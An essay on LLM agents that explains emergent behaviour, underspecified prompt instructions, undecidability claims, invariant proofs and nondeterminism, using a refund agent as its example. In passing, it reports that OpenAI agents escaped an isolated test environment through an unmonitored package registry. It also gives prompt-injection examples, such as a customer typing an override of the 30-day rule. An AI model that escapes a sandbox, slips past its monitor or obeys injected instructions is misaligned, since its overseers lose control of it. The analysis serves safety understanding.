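# Emergent Behaviour in LLM Agents and the Limits of Documenting Their Intended Logic

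## What an LLM agent is made of, and what emergent behaviour means

An LLM agent is a software system in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task ends. Companies build agents to write software, search for information and handle customer requests. Developers of an ordinary program set its steps beforehand, but an agent's model chooses them at run time, based on its training, its written instructions and the data it receives.

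An agent's intended logic is what its developers meant it to do and the basis on which they meant it to decide. The agent can also show emergent behaviour, which arises from its parts acting together and appears in none of them alone. A document can therefore describe the intended logic accurately and still misdescribe the agent.

### The parts

The model is a trained network that takes in text and outputs probabilities for the next token, which may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Software around the network selects one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, building the answer one token at a time. The exact text given to the model in one call is the context. The probabilities depend only on the context and what the network learned in training.

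The context includes the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions, and descriptions of the tools, which are functions such as a database lookup or a payment. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) states that an LLM cannot act and can only produce text. To use a tool, the model therefore writes a call, a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and the values to pass to it, and the surrounding system executes the call.

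That surrounding system is the harness, the ordinary code that assembles the context, runs the tool calls and determines when to stop. Many harnesses also keep a memory, which is stored text from earlier steps or conversations that the code can put back into the context. Memory is part of the runtime data, along with user messages, documents and tool results. The developers choose the model and write the prompt, the tools and the harness in advance, but they see the runtime data only afterwards, if they look at it.

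The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Weber found that some authors apply it to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while others require tools, planning or some control over the flow of execution. She adopts the widest meaning. *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, is closer to the narrower one and describes agents as typically "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The loop matters most for what follows because it lets one choice change the input to the next.

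### A refund agent and its loop

An online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. The agent has four tools: look up an order, refund a payment, give store credit, and escalate the case to a human employee. The shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery and requires human approval for any refund above $200. Both rules are written as plain sentences in the system prompt.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, use a very similar agent to explain their notation for the loop. They number the rounds r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write the agent's state before round r as

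Sᵣ = (G, Cᵣ, Mᵣ, Toolsᵣ, Eᵣ).

From this state the harness builds a context, and the model generates an output Yᵣ, a sequence of tokens. The remaining steps are

Aᵣ = Parse(Yᵣ), Oᵣ = ℰ(Aᵣ; Eᵣ), Sᵣ₊₁ = Update(Sᵣ, Yᵣ, Aᵣ, Oᵣ).

The harness extracts an action from the model's text, the outside world returns an observation, and the harness combines all of this into a new state. The whole round is Sᵣ → Yᵣ → Aᵣ → Oᵣ → Sᵣ₊₁.

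| Symbol | Meaning | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| G | The user's goal | Money back for a faulty kettle |
| Cᵣ | Conversation so far | The customer's messages and the agent's replies |
| Mᵣ | Memory and retrieved material | Notes from an earlier complaint, if any |
| Toolsᵣ | Tools available in this round | Look up order, refund, store credit, escalate |
| Eᵣ | State of the environment | Order database, payment service, today's date |
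| Yᵣ | The model's output | Text that contains a tool call or a reply |
| Aᵣ | The action parsed from it | "Refund $64 on this order" |
| ℰ | The response of tools and environment to an action | The payment service carries out the refund |
| Oᵣ | What comes back | "Payment returned" |

In an ordinary run, a customer writes that her kettle leaks, gives the order number and asks for a refund. In round 1, the context holds the system prompt, the four tool descriptions and her message. The model outputs a call to look up the order, the harness runs the query, and the database returns a price of $64 and a delivery date twelve days ago. The harness adds this result to the context. In round 2, the model outputs a refund call for $64, and the payment service confirms it. In round 3, the model writes the customer a short message with no tool call, which the harness treats as the end of the run. If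 the rounds had continued, a fixed limit on their number would have ended the run. Anthropic describes such a limit as common practice.

The state includes more than the context. In round 1 the delivery date was already in the order database, and so in E₁, but not in the text the model received. It could affect the decision only after the lookup, which the model's own output triggered, added it to the context. If the harness stores the contexts, outputs, calls and results in order, that record is the trace of the run.

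### Agents and workflows

The shop could have used nearly the same parts to build what developers call a workflow. The program would extract the order number, query the database, compare the delivery date with today's date, send anything above $200 to an employee, refund the rest and call on the model only to word the reply. Anthropic defines a workflow as a process directed by predefined code paths, whereas in an agent the LLM directs its own steps and tool use. Weber adds that a workflow may contain branches, but no model composes the sequence.

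A workflow is much easier to document than an agent. An engineer who reads the workflow's code can list every route through it, including the route for a $250 order delivered 29 days ago. The agent's code contains little beyond the loop, and it allows a run to begin with a lookup, a question to the customer or an escalation. But the agent can handle requests that nobody planned for, which is why Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended problems where developers cannot fix a path in advance. Many real systems put some steps in code and leave others to the model, so it makes sense to ask which of the two makes each decision.

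### Emergent behaviour

Philosophy offers a definition precise enough to use for behaviour that no list of routes contains. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers a system of small parts, with a rule (the "microdynamic") for how the states of the parts change, and with external conditions such as the starting position. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the rule and the external conditions "but only by simulation", that is, by working through the steps in order.

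His main illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. On a grid of cells, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive one step earlier, and a living cell survives if two or three were. A few lines of reasoning are enough to show that a square of four living cells never changes, because each has three living neighbours and no dead cell nearby has three. The R pentomino, a pattern of five cells, follows the same rule, but as far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever was to run the game. It settles down after 1103 steps.

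Weak emergence is not mysterious, since every step follows the rule. Bedau contrasts it with "strong" emergence, in which a whole has causal powers that its parts and their interactions cannot account for, and which he thinks is of no use to science. His later paper *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* explains that the other extreme is properties that are merely "resultant". For example, anyone who knows that all the points of a figure are the same distance from one centre can conclude that the figure is a circle without drawing it.

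The refund agent has properties of both sorts. Suppose the refund function's code rejects any payment that would bring the total refunded on an order above what the customer paid. Then the refund tool never overpays, which is a resultant property that can be confirmed by reading a few lines of code. Now suppose a review of a year's traces shows that customers who write a day or two late are usually refused, but those who mention a child's birthday get store credit. The system prompt contains the 30-day rule, and the description of the credit tool contains the phrase "for goodwill gestures". The model has some tendency from training to respond softly to stories like the ones these customers tell. None of these parts contains a rule about birthdays, so somebody had to run the agent to find the pattern.

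In Bedau's terms, the loop is the microdynamic. The external conditions are the customer's message, the contents of the database and any random draws in token selection, because he counts the accidents of a nondeterministic system as external conditions. His definition is harder to apply to agents where it rules out any way of deriving the behaviour without simulation, even one nobody has found, because it would be very hard to show that none exists for a network of this size. The later paper, however, allows for degrees of emergence, including one for properties that could in principle be derived without simulation but that people must simulate in practice. This weaker claim is defensible for agents, while the stronger one is not.

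Emergent behaviour can still be predictable. If the Game of Life is changed so that living cells survive only with exactly three living neighbours, instead of two or three, every starting pattern quickly shrinks to a small stable remnant. Bedau treats this as a law that people learned by watching many games, yet he still classes the outcomes as weakly emergent. A shop that has watched ten thousand refund conversations may likewise forecast the next thousand rather well. But the shop has observed only one configuration, meaning particular versions of the model, prompt, tools, harness and settings. The Game of Life example is a reason to be cautious about applying the forecast to a changed configuration, since changing one condition in the rule produced quite different large-scale behaviour.

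Some researchers define "emergent" more strictly. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that the lack of a shortcut is not enough, and that the large-scale states must also be compressible, so that a shorter description captures them. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, also require a new and simpler description that predicts the system without the small details. They add that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because their designers aimed at the large-scale behaviour. That objection is reasonable for the kettle refund, which the shop wanted, but weaker for the birthday credits, which nobody aimed at and which one sentence describes. A single odd refund would probably fail the stricter tests. But the weaker property is enough to make an agent hard to document, because reading the parts does not reveal the behaviour.

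### Emergent abilities, groups of agents and plain errors

Most writing on language models uses "emergent" in a different sense. In 2022 Wei and colleagues applied it to abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In a typical case that Krakauer and colleagues recount, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1% on a test of three-digit addition, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. A follow-up study found that some such jumps become gradual improvements when success is measured on a more continuous scale, but other researchers have questioned how general that finding is.

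*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) connects this debate to Bedau by arguing that the abilities a model will acquire cannot be derived without training it. All of this concerns how models acquire abilities. An agent's behaviour comes from running an already trained model in a loop, and it could be emergent even if every ability of the model had grown smoothly with size.

Researchers also speak of emergence in populations of agents, where they study what "global structure emerges out of local agents interactions" (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). In one experiment, summarised in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), groups of up to 200 LLM agents played a naming game in pairs. The groups converged on a shared name without central coordination, and developed biases towards particular names even where the individual agents had none. The reasoning resembles Bedau's,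 but the parts are whole agents. The refund agent works alone, and its parts are those of the loop.

Distinguishing emergence from error is harder. Engineers had already met this problem in conventional software. Mogul warned in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* that unwanted emergent behaviour would increase as systems became more complex and interconnected. In *Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby asked whether such failures are emergent or just unexpected. He answered "Probably the latter", although he saw some use in treating them as different in kind. Surprise is a poor criterion because it depends on how carefully somebody looked beforehand.

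A better one is whether a defect in a single part explains the behaviour. If the lookup tool returns the order date under the label "delivery date", the agent will turn away customers who are still within their 30 days. An engineer who reads the faulty line can predict the refusals, and correcting the line ends them. No faulty line explains the birthday credits. Whether they count as a fault depends on what the shop intended, and the head of customer service might be delighted with them.

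### Where the intended logic sits

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that establishes intended behaviour, constraints and conditions for acceptance. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers across five stages of development and found that requirements had the smallest share of contributions and testing had the largest.

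The refund agent's intended logic is spread across several places. The ban on overpayment is in code, and the harness applies it to every refund call. The 30-day rule and the $200 limit are in the system prompt, so they take effect only through the model's output. The purpose of store credit appears only in a tool description. Developers can easily overlook tool descriptions, yet Anthropic reports that its engineers spent more time on the tools of one coding agent than on its overall prompt. That agent's model made mistakes with relative file paths after it had left the root directory. The mistakes stopped when the engineers changed the tool's definition to always require absolute paths.

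Opinions differ on how far the system prompt determines an agent's behaviour. Weber writes that it defines the behaviour and that the model is in principle interchangeable. Ge and colleagues treat behaviour as the product of interactions among the model, control code, configuration and interfaces. Weber's description suits a developer who is deciding what to write. Experiments that swap the model but keep the prompt unchanged can test whether it also predicts what an agent will do.

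Some of the intended logic may exist only in someone's head. Suppose the shop's support manager has always understood the $200 limit to apply to a whole order. A customer returns two $120 items from one order, and the agent refunds them in two payments. The refund function accepts both because together they do not exceed the price of the order. The system prompt requires approval for "any refund above $200", and neither payment is. The manager would call this a breach of policy, but her understanding of the limit is not written anywhere in the system.

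## Theory: why instructions do not fix an agent's actions as a query fixes its answer

The shop's refund policy takes up two sentences of the system prompt. A programmer could also write it as a database query, which would settle every case the sentences leave open. Randomness explains only part of this difference, and the number of possible actions explains almost none of it.

### The refund rule as a query

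Suppose the shop keeps its refund requests in a table. Each row holds an order number, an amount in dollars and the number of days between delivery and request.

| order_no | amount | days |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 64 | 12 |
| 102 | 250 | 29 |
| 103 | 40 | 31 |

In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, the policy becomes:

```
SELECT order_no,
       CASE WHEN days > 30    THEN 'refuse'
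            WHEN amount > 200 THEN 'ask a human'
            ELSE 'refund' END AS decision
FROM requests;
```

For each row, the database uses the first condition that holds. Order 101, the leaking kettle, gets "refund", order 102 gets "ask a human" and order 103 gets "refuse". Anyone who knows SQL can work out the result on paper, even for rows not in the table. For example, a $250 order returned after 31 days would get "refuse" because the test on days comes first.

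The database can read the whole table, or find the late requests through an index, a separate sorted list like the one at the back of a book. It may use a different execution plan next month, when the table has grown, but the answer for these three rows will be the same.

Early databases did not offer this independence. IBM's *The relational database* recounts that specialists in the 1960s often had to write an entire program to get one piece of information. *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks* (Codd, 1970) shows how easily such programs broke. It lists five tree structures in which a company might store the same facts about parts and projects. A program that prints the parts used in one project, if written for one of these structures, fails on at least three of the others.

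Codd's remedy was to treat a table as a relation in the mathematical sense. Given sets S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ, a relation is a set of n-tuples whose first element comes from S₁, whose second comes from S₂, and so on. The requests table is a set of three triples. A set has no order, so the order of the rows is immaterial, and an index is no part of the set at all. A query Q then amounts to a function from the state of the database, D, to a new relation Q(D), and every correct execution plan p must deliver that relation:

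runₚ(Q, D) = Q(D) for every p.

Codd's relations vary over time, so a query's answer may change when the rows do. But the text of the query and the state of the data together determine a single answer. Codd did not discuss implementations, so the equation is a requirement for database software and does not show that a given product meets it.

Even in SQL, a query does not always fix its answer. Without an ORDER BY clause, the database may return the rows in any order, which matters if a program acts only on the first row. Volatile functions, such as those that return the current time or a random number, can return a different value at each call. If the query calculated the days from today's date, the same text and the same table could produce a refund today and a refusal tomorrow. Other transactions may also change the table while the query runs, and under looser isolation settings the query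 can read a mixture of old and new values. In each case, an engineer can identify the missing information, whether it is a sort order, a clock reading, a random seed, or the exact data that the query read, and supplying it leaves only one possible answer.

### The same rule in English

The agent's version of the policy reads: "Customers can get a refund within 30 days of delivery. Any refund above $200 needs human approval." The most obvious difference from the query is that English has no defined semantics, meaning no rule that assigns each text one function like Q. The two sentences don't determine whether the agent should refuse a $250 request on day 31 or send it to an employee, who might make an exception. In the SQL query, the order of the conditions determines which happens.

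The customer who returns two $120 items from one order raises the same problem. An SQL programmer has to decide whether to test each row or the sum of the rows with the same order number, because these are different queries. She may choose wrongly, but a colleague can read the query and see what she chose. With the English policy, the model makes that choice during the run.

A language model turns the sentences in its system prompt, along with the rest of the context, into probabilities for what comes next, whereas a database applies the conditions in a query to decide which rows qualify. Adding a sentence to the prompt therefore changes the probabilities. In a toy example from Hydari and Iqbal, a model that has just read "refund order please" gives a probability of 0.637 to looking up the order, 0.202 to escalating the case, 0.142 to asking for clarification and 0.019 to denying the request.

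Researchers who want to check agents formally have to deal with this gap before they can start. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such checks, represents an agent's plan as a sequence of actions π = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) and a safety rule as a formula φ. The check tests whether π ⊨ φ, meaning that the plan satisfies the rule. Somebody must first translate the English policy into φ, and the survey counts this "semantic gap" among the field's main open problems. If the translation is wrong, a checker can apply φ correctly every time and still enforce a rule the shop did not intend.

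When the developer writes the instructions, the agent's input is also less complete than the query's. The query's text stays the same between executions, and the database keeps it separate from the data. If a customer types "ignore the 30-day limit" into a comment field, those words are stored as data and the query's conditions do not change. An agent's model, by contrast, reads the policy and the customer's words in the same context. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK*, a review of research on agent security, that this blurs the line between what the user wants and what an attacker has planted. In their example, an agent with permission to read email might summarise meeting notes or extract password-reset links, depending on the text it reads.

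Databases have a version of this weakness, called SQL injection, which occurs when a program pastes a customer's text into a query. Programmers prevent it by passing the text as a parameter, which the database never interprets as SQL. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over other text, but this only makes the models more likely to follow it and doesn't separate instructions from data the way a parameter does.

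An agent also differs from a SELECT query because it runs in a loop. The query reads the data and ends, whereas the agent's first action shapes the context for its second. If a customer writes on day 31 and the agent looks up the order at once, the late date is in the context before she has explained anything. If the agent first asks what went wrong, a story about a child's birthday may be there before the date is. These two openings differ by only a few tokens, but Hydari and Iqbal describe how such a small difference grows, because a changed token changes the tokens after it and a changed action changes everything the agent reads from then on. A programmer can also chain queries so that each depends on the result of the last, but the code determines which query follows which result.

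### Why size alone is not the obstacle

With four tools and one tool call in each of ten steps, the refund agent has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible tool sequences. This count excludes the amounts, the wording of the replies and the runs that stop early. There are far more possible sequences of tokens. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁹³, different continuations of only twenty tokens.

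The CASE expression covers every possible input to the query in three lines, even though the query has far more possible inputs than the agent has tool sequences. If amounts are whole dollars from 1 to 1,000 and delays run from 0 to 99 days, there are 100,000 possible combinations for a row, ignoring order numbers, and 10¹⁵ for a table of three rows. That is nearly a billion times the number of tool sequences, and longer tables have even more. A large number of possible runs therefore does not by itself make an agent impossible to document.

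The agent has no short description of its behaviour that people can read. In one sense the network and the harness are a description, since together they form a finite program that determines the probabilities in every situation. But a large model has billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to work out from them what will happen on day 31.

The number of possible tool sequences matters more once the shop has to rely on testing. A thousand test runs, each with a different sequence, would cover less than 0.1% of them. The shop could draw conclusions about the rest only if it had some reason to think that the untested cases resemble the tested ones. For the query, the text provides that reason.

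### Underspecification

Instructions can leave several behaviours open even when every word in them is clear. The standard account of this comes from research on trained models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a problem underspecified if many distinct solutions solve it equally well, as with the equation x + y = 10. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. The researchers write F* for this set of near-best models. If the models in F* behave differently in other conditions, the developer cannot tell from a good test score which of them she has.

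Their clearest example is a standard model of an epidemic. The number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D,

where N is the population, S the number of people who can still catch the disease, β the rate of transmission and D the average number of days for which a person is infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S is close to N and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. The early case counts reveal this one number and cannot separate β from D. For instance, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. Yet the usual formula for the peak has about 30% of the population infected at once in the first epidemic and under 5% in the second.

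D'Amour and colleagues generated data from this model and fitted β and D to the early part. Two of their fits matched the observed infections identically but predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. The fit the procedure returned depended on the arbitrary starting value of D. The equations were not at fault, because they had also generated the data.

Real data gave similar results. The researchers built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure from genetic data, varying which genetic marker represented each cluster of nearly interchangeable markers. The models performed about equally well on British test data. Their performance varied much more on people outside that group, and their British scores predicted it poorly (a rank correlation of 0.135). This variation distinguishes underspecification from the more familiar problem of misleading training data, which should give models built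 by the same procedure the same defects.

The same reasoning applies to system prompts, although these results concern training sets and do not directly measure how often prompts cause such trouble. Measuring that requires experiments on agents. Suppose the shop tests its agent on fifty past requests, none of which involves two items from one order. An agent that applies the $200 limit to each payment and one that applies it to the whole order could both pass all fifty, so the shop could not tell from a perfect score which one it has.

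The agent's case is worse in one respect. Training selects one member of F* for a classifier, but an agent might apply the limit per payment in one run and per order in the next.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing for every required behaviour that the ordinary test does not guarantee. They also note that epidemiologists narrow the choice with outside knowledge, such as medical data on how long patients stay infectious. The shop could likewise add the whole-order rule to the prompt and test it with two $120 returns. That would deal with one ambiguity that the support manager happened to notice, but the shop still would not know how many others remain.

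### Deterministic does not mean predictable

A system is deterministic if the same complete input always gives the same output. For the purposes of documentation, it is predictable if someone can tell beforehand what it will do. People often confuse the two and expect an agent to become predictable when they switch off its randomness.

Hydari and Iqbal show how far determinism can go. Under controlled conditions, chance enters only when the software draws a token, and the draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, which is itself a deterministic algorithm. If Rᵣ is the state of this generator in round r, the model's output is

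Yᵣ = D_λ(P_θ(· | Sᵣ), Rᵣ),

where P_θ stands for the model's probabilities and D_λ for the procedure that selects tokens from them. Two copies of the model with the same context, generator state and numerical conditions will select the same first token. Their contexts are then still the same, so they select the same second token, and so on to the end. Like the query that reads the clock, the agent is a function once someone has listed all of its inputs. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, use this idea in their proofs, where they replace an agent that makes random choices with a deterministic one that receives the random bits as extra input.

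None of this helps the shop predict what its agent will do. The Game of Life is deterministic too, and people still had to run the R pentomino to find out what it would do. If the software always takes the most probable token, the toy model above will look up the order every time it reads "refund order please". But that does not tell anyone what the most probable token will be after a message that no customer has sent yet, or ensure that two customers who word the same request slightly differently will get the same treatment.

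An agent can be random and still be predictable in some respects. For example, the refund function's code prevents overpayment whichever tokens the software draws.

### The undecidability argument

Some researchers argue on mathematical grounds that nobody could ever predict an agent's behaviour. They start from Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the short proof. Suppose a program D always determines this correctly. Then we can write a program G that takes the number of any program and runs D to check whether that program stops when given its own number as input. G then runs for ever if D outputs yes and stops if D outputs no. When G receives its own number, it stops if and only if D outputs that it does not, so D cannot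 exist.

Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning every property that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof. Given any program M and input w, the proof builds a new program that first runs M on w and then behaves like a program known to have the property. If M never stops on w, the new program never produces anything, and the proof assumes that such a program lacks the property (if it has the property, the proof uses a program known to lack it instead). The new program therefore has the property exactly if M stops on w, so a universal checker for the property would solve Turing's problem.

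Shi and colleagues apply the argument to agents. According to research they cite, an LLM with external memory and repeated tool use can carry out any computation. They imagine an agent whose system prompt instructs it to simulate M on w and to perform a forbidden deletion if and only if M stops. A verifier that could decide for every agent whether it will keep to its permissions could also decide whether M stops, so no such verifier exists. They conclude that quantifying an agent's risk in advance is impossible.

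The construction assumes that the agent will follow its system prompt without error for as many steps as M needs, but real agents lack such a tight link between instructions and actions. Franco and Gershenson avoid this problem with an agent that uses a tool to run a program p on the user's input and, if p ever returns a result, requests a dangerous program. The agent is unsafe on exactly those inputs on which p stops. The difficulty comes almost entirely from the tool, which can run arbitrary programs. Their construction does not apply to the refund agent, which has no such tool. Its four tools always return, and its harness ends every run after a fixed number of rounds.

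A more general objection is that Rice's theorem also covers ordinary programs, including the code of the shop's old-fashioned workflow and of the database engine. Even for queries, no algorithm can decide in general whether two of them give the same answer on every possible database. Engineers document all of these accurately, so undecidability cannot be the difference between the agent and the query.

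The theorem also leaves open what people can prove about a particular program. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, say it is a misreading to conclude that nobody can prove a given program safe because there is no universal procedure. Franco and Gershenson agree, but they show that any certification method fixed in advance will miss some safe agents.

Some programs defeat every known method of checking. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been unable to settle since 1742. However, his simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the obstacle typically comes from programs built to defeat the checker. This is only mildly reassuring, because a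 refund agent is not much like a random program.

The step from undecidability to risk is the weakest part of the argument by Shi and colleagues. Rice's theorem concerns yes-or-no answers that must be right for every program, while risk is a matter of probability. Franco and Gershenson themselves propose a suitable measure, under which an agent is (ε, h)-safe if an input drawn from a stated distribution has a probability below ε of leading to a dangerous request within h steps. The shop could estimate this probability by running the agent on a sample of past requests.

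Franco and Gershenson warn that the measure is useless against an attacker, who does not pick messages from the usual distribution. This warning supports Shi and colleagues' case better than their own theorem does, because they assume an adversary who can manipulate prompts, retrieved content and tool descriptions. An estimate from ordinary traffic offers little protection against such an adversary because nobody knows what the attacker will send, which would be true even if every property of every program were decidable.

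Real computers are finite, which removes undecidability in principle. Franco and Gershenson consider a deterministic agent whose context holds at most L entries, whose tool results are numbers from 0 to B, and whose tools have a time limit. Such an agent must stop or return to an earlier context within (B + 3)ᴸ rounds, so simulating it for long enough shows whether it is safe, if a program can recognise a dangerous request.

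A verifier that can only observe how the agent responds to contexts needs, in the worst case, (B + 1)ᴸ + L − 1 observations, which is more than ten billion for ten entries with ten possible values each. The problem is still hard with access to the agent's full description, because it is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method for those. A limit on the running time makes every rule checkable, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must use nearly all of that time on some programs. These are worst cases, and a particular agent may be far easier to analyse.

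### Proving a limit on one agent

A proof about one agent can cover infinitely many runs without checking each one. Kang and Kim explain that such a proof usually relies on an invariant, a property that holds at the start, remains true after every step, and rules out the unwanted event.

In the refund agent, let P be what the customer paid for an order and R the total refunded on it so far. The refund function pays x dollars only if R + x ≤ P. The invariant R ≤ P holds at the start, when R is zero. If a refund call succeeds, the new total is R + x, which the code has already checked is at most P. R doesn't change if the call fails, or when the agent looks up an order, gives store credit or escalates a case. By induction on the number of steps, R never exceeds P in any of the 1,048,576 tool sequences, or in longer ones, whatever the customer writes and whatever the model outputs.

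For the same reason, the proof cannot be repeated for the 30-day rule while that rule is only in the system prompt. The model can output a refund call on day 31, and no code will stop it. If the developers added a date check to the refund function, a similar proof would work.

Such a proof still depends on assumptions, of which Kang and Kim name four: the program that checks the proof works correctly, the underlying mathematical theory is consistent, the formal definition of safety captures what people mean by it, and the system that was proved safe matches the one in use. The last two would matter most to the shop. Two refund calls that run at the same time may both read R before either updates it, and both may then pass the test. The proof therefore holds only if the database makes one call wait for the other and the refund function is the only way to pay money back. Kang and Kim recall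 that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment through its package registry, a route that the environment's monitor did not control.

The definition can also be too narrow. R does not include store credit, so an agent that refunds the $64 for the kettle and then adds $64 in credit never violates the invariant. The shop has to run the agent to find out how often it would do that.

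## Repeated runs: how much an unchanged agent varies

The shop can send the same request many times and count how often its agent refunds $64 for a kettle and then adds $64 in store credit. If the configuration and the request stay the same, any difference between runs must come from the random draw of tokens, the computers that run the model, or changes in the data the agent reads.

### Sampling and temperature

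At each step, a model produces a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is a setting called the temperature.

Suppose only two tokens have a realistic chance of coming next after a customer's message. One begins a refund call, with a score of 2.0, and the other begins an escalation, with a score of 1.5. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39 and 4.48, so the probabilities are 62% and 38%. At a temperature of 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the scores to 4.0 and 3.0, and the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The model's original scores are the same in both cases, but the lower temperature makes the higher-scoring token more likely.

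The software then draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, it selects the refund if the number is below 0.62 and the escalation otherwise, so about 38% of customers with the same complaint would be waiting for a human employee.

In the toy model of Hydari and Iqbal, the probability of looking up the order rises from 0.637 at a temperature of 1 to 0.869 at 0.5, and falls to 0.453 at 2. At a temperature of 2, even an outright denial has a probability of 0.079. Developers can also exclude unlikely tokens before the draw, for example with top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable. This could rule out the denial, but the agent could still choose the refund or the escalation.

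The formula doesn't work at a temperature of 0, because it would divide by zero. Software that offers this setting usually skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score, which engineers call greedy decoding. It should then choose the refund token every time.

### Why temperature 0 still varies

In practice, greedy decoding on a shared server often produces different texts from the same input because of rounding. Computers store these scores with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1230, it rounds the result, 1234, to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. But if it first adds the two 4s and then adds 8 to 1230, it gets 1238, which it rounds to 1240.

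The order of the additions can depend on how busy the server is, because providers process requests from many users together in a batch. With a large batch, each processor core can compute whole sums. With a small one, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split a sum between several cores and combine the partial results. The same request from a shop can therefore get slightly different scores at noon and at midnight.

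The AI company Thinking Machines argued for this explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). Its researchers wrote that running a language model normally involves no operation whose result depends on which parallel core finishes first, though many engineers had blamed the unpredictable finishing order for the variation. The server is deterministic in the sense that the same set of simultaneous requests always produces the same outputs. But a user can't see or control the other requests, so her own results vary unpredictably.

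They tested this by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. They got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

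The researchers then replaced the relevant calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers became identical, which is strong evidence that they had found the cause in this setup. The change also made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU (the type of processor that usually runs these models), 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the ordinary software.

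Higher numerical precision also reduces this variation. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The accuracy of one small reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve setups with a common 16-bit number format, and zero with 32-bit numbers. On other tests some variation remained at 32 bits, but it was much smaller. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, so rounding can change a token at many points. In one example, the words "know" and "have" had probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91% in one setup, and 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so greedy decoding chose "know" in the first and "have" in the second.

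Storing every number in 32 bits doubles the memory a model needs, so Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model in 16 bits and doing only the calculations in 32.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) later examined the probabilities themselves by repeating the same calculations in batches of different sizes. They found that rounding noticeably changed probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 but had much less effect on those near 0 or 1. They conclude that rounding probably also affects text generated above temperature 0. When a choice is split 62% to 38%, though, the random draw would produce different decisions even if rounding never changed the probabilities. More usefully for developers, they suggest that the token probabilities from a single run might indicate how vulnerable that run is to rounding.

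A shop that runs its own model could use these methods by paying for the extra computing, but one that rents a model over the internet depends on what the provider offers. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed, the starting value of the pseudo-random generator, usually cannot remove variation that comes from a provider's servers. A fixed seed also cannot keep the order database unchanged or prevent a payment service from timing out. Repeating a run exactly therefore also requires a saved copy of everything the agent read.

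### How small differences grow

Suppose two runs of an agent have a 98% chance of choosing the same action at each step. If the steps are independent, the probability that the runs agree throughout n steps is 0.98ⁿ. That is about 94% over the three rounds of the kettle refund, 67% over 20 steps and 36% over 50 steps.

Real steps are unlikely to be so uniform. The Feynman answers agreed completely for 102 tokens, then split where two continuations were both reasonable. An agent may likewise look up the order first in nearly every run and vary only when deciding how to handle a late request. A single decision can account for most of the variation, and the average agreement per step would not show this.

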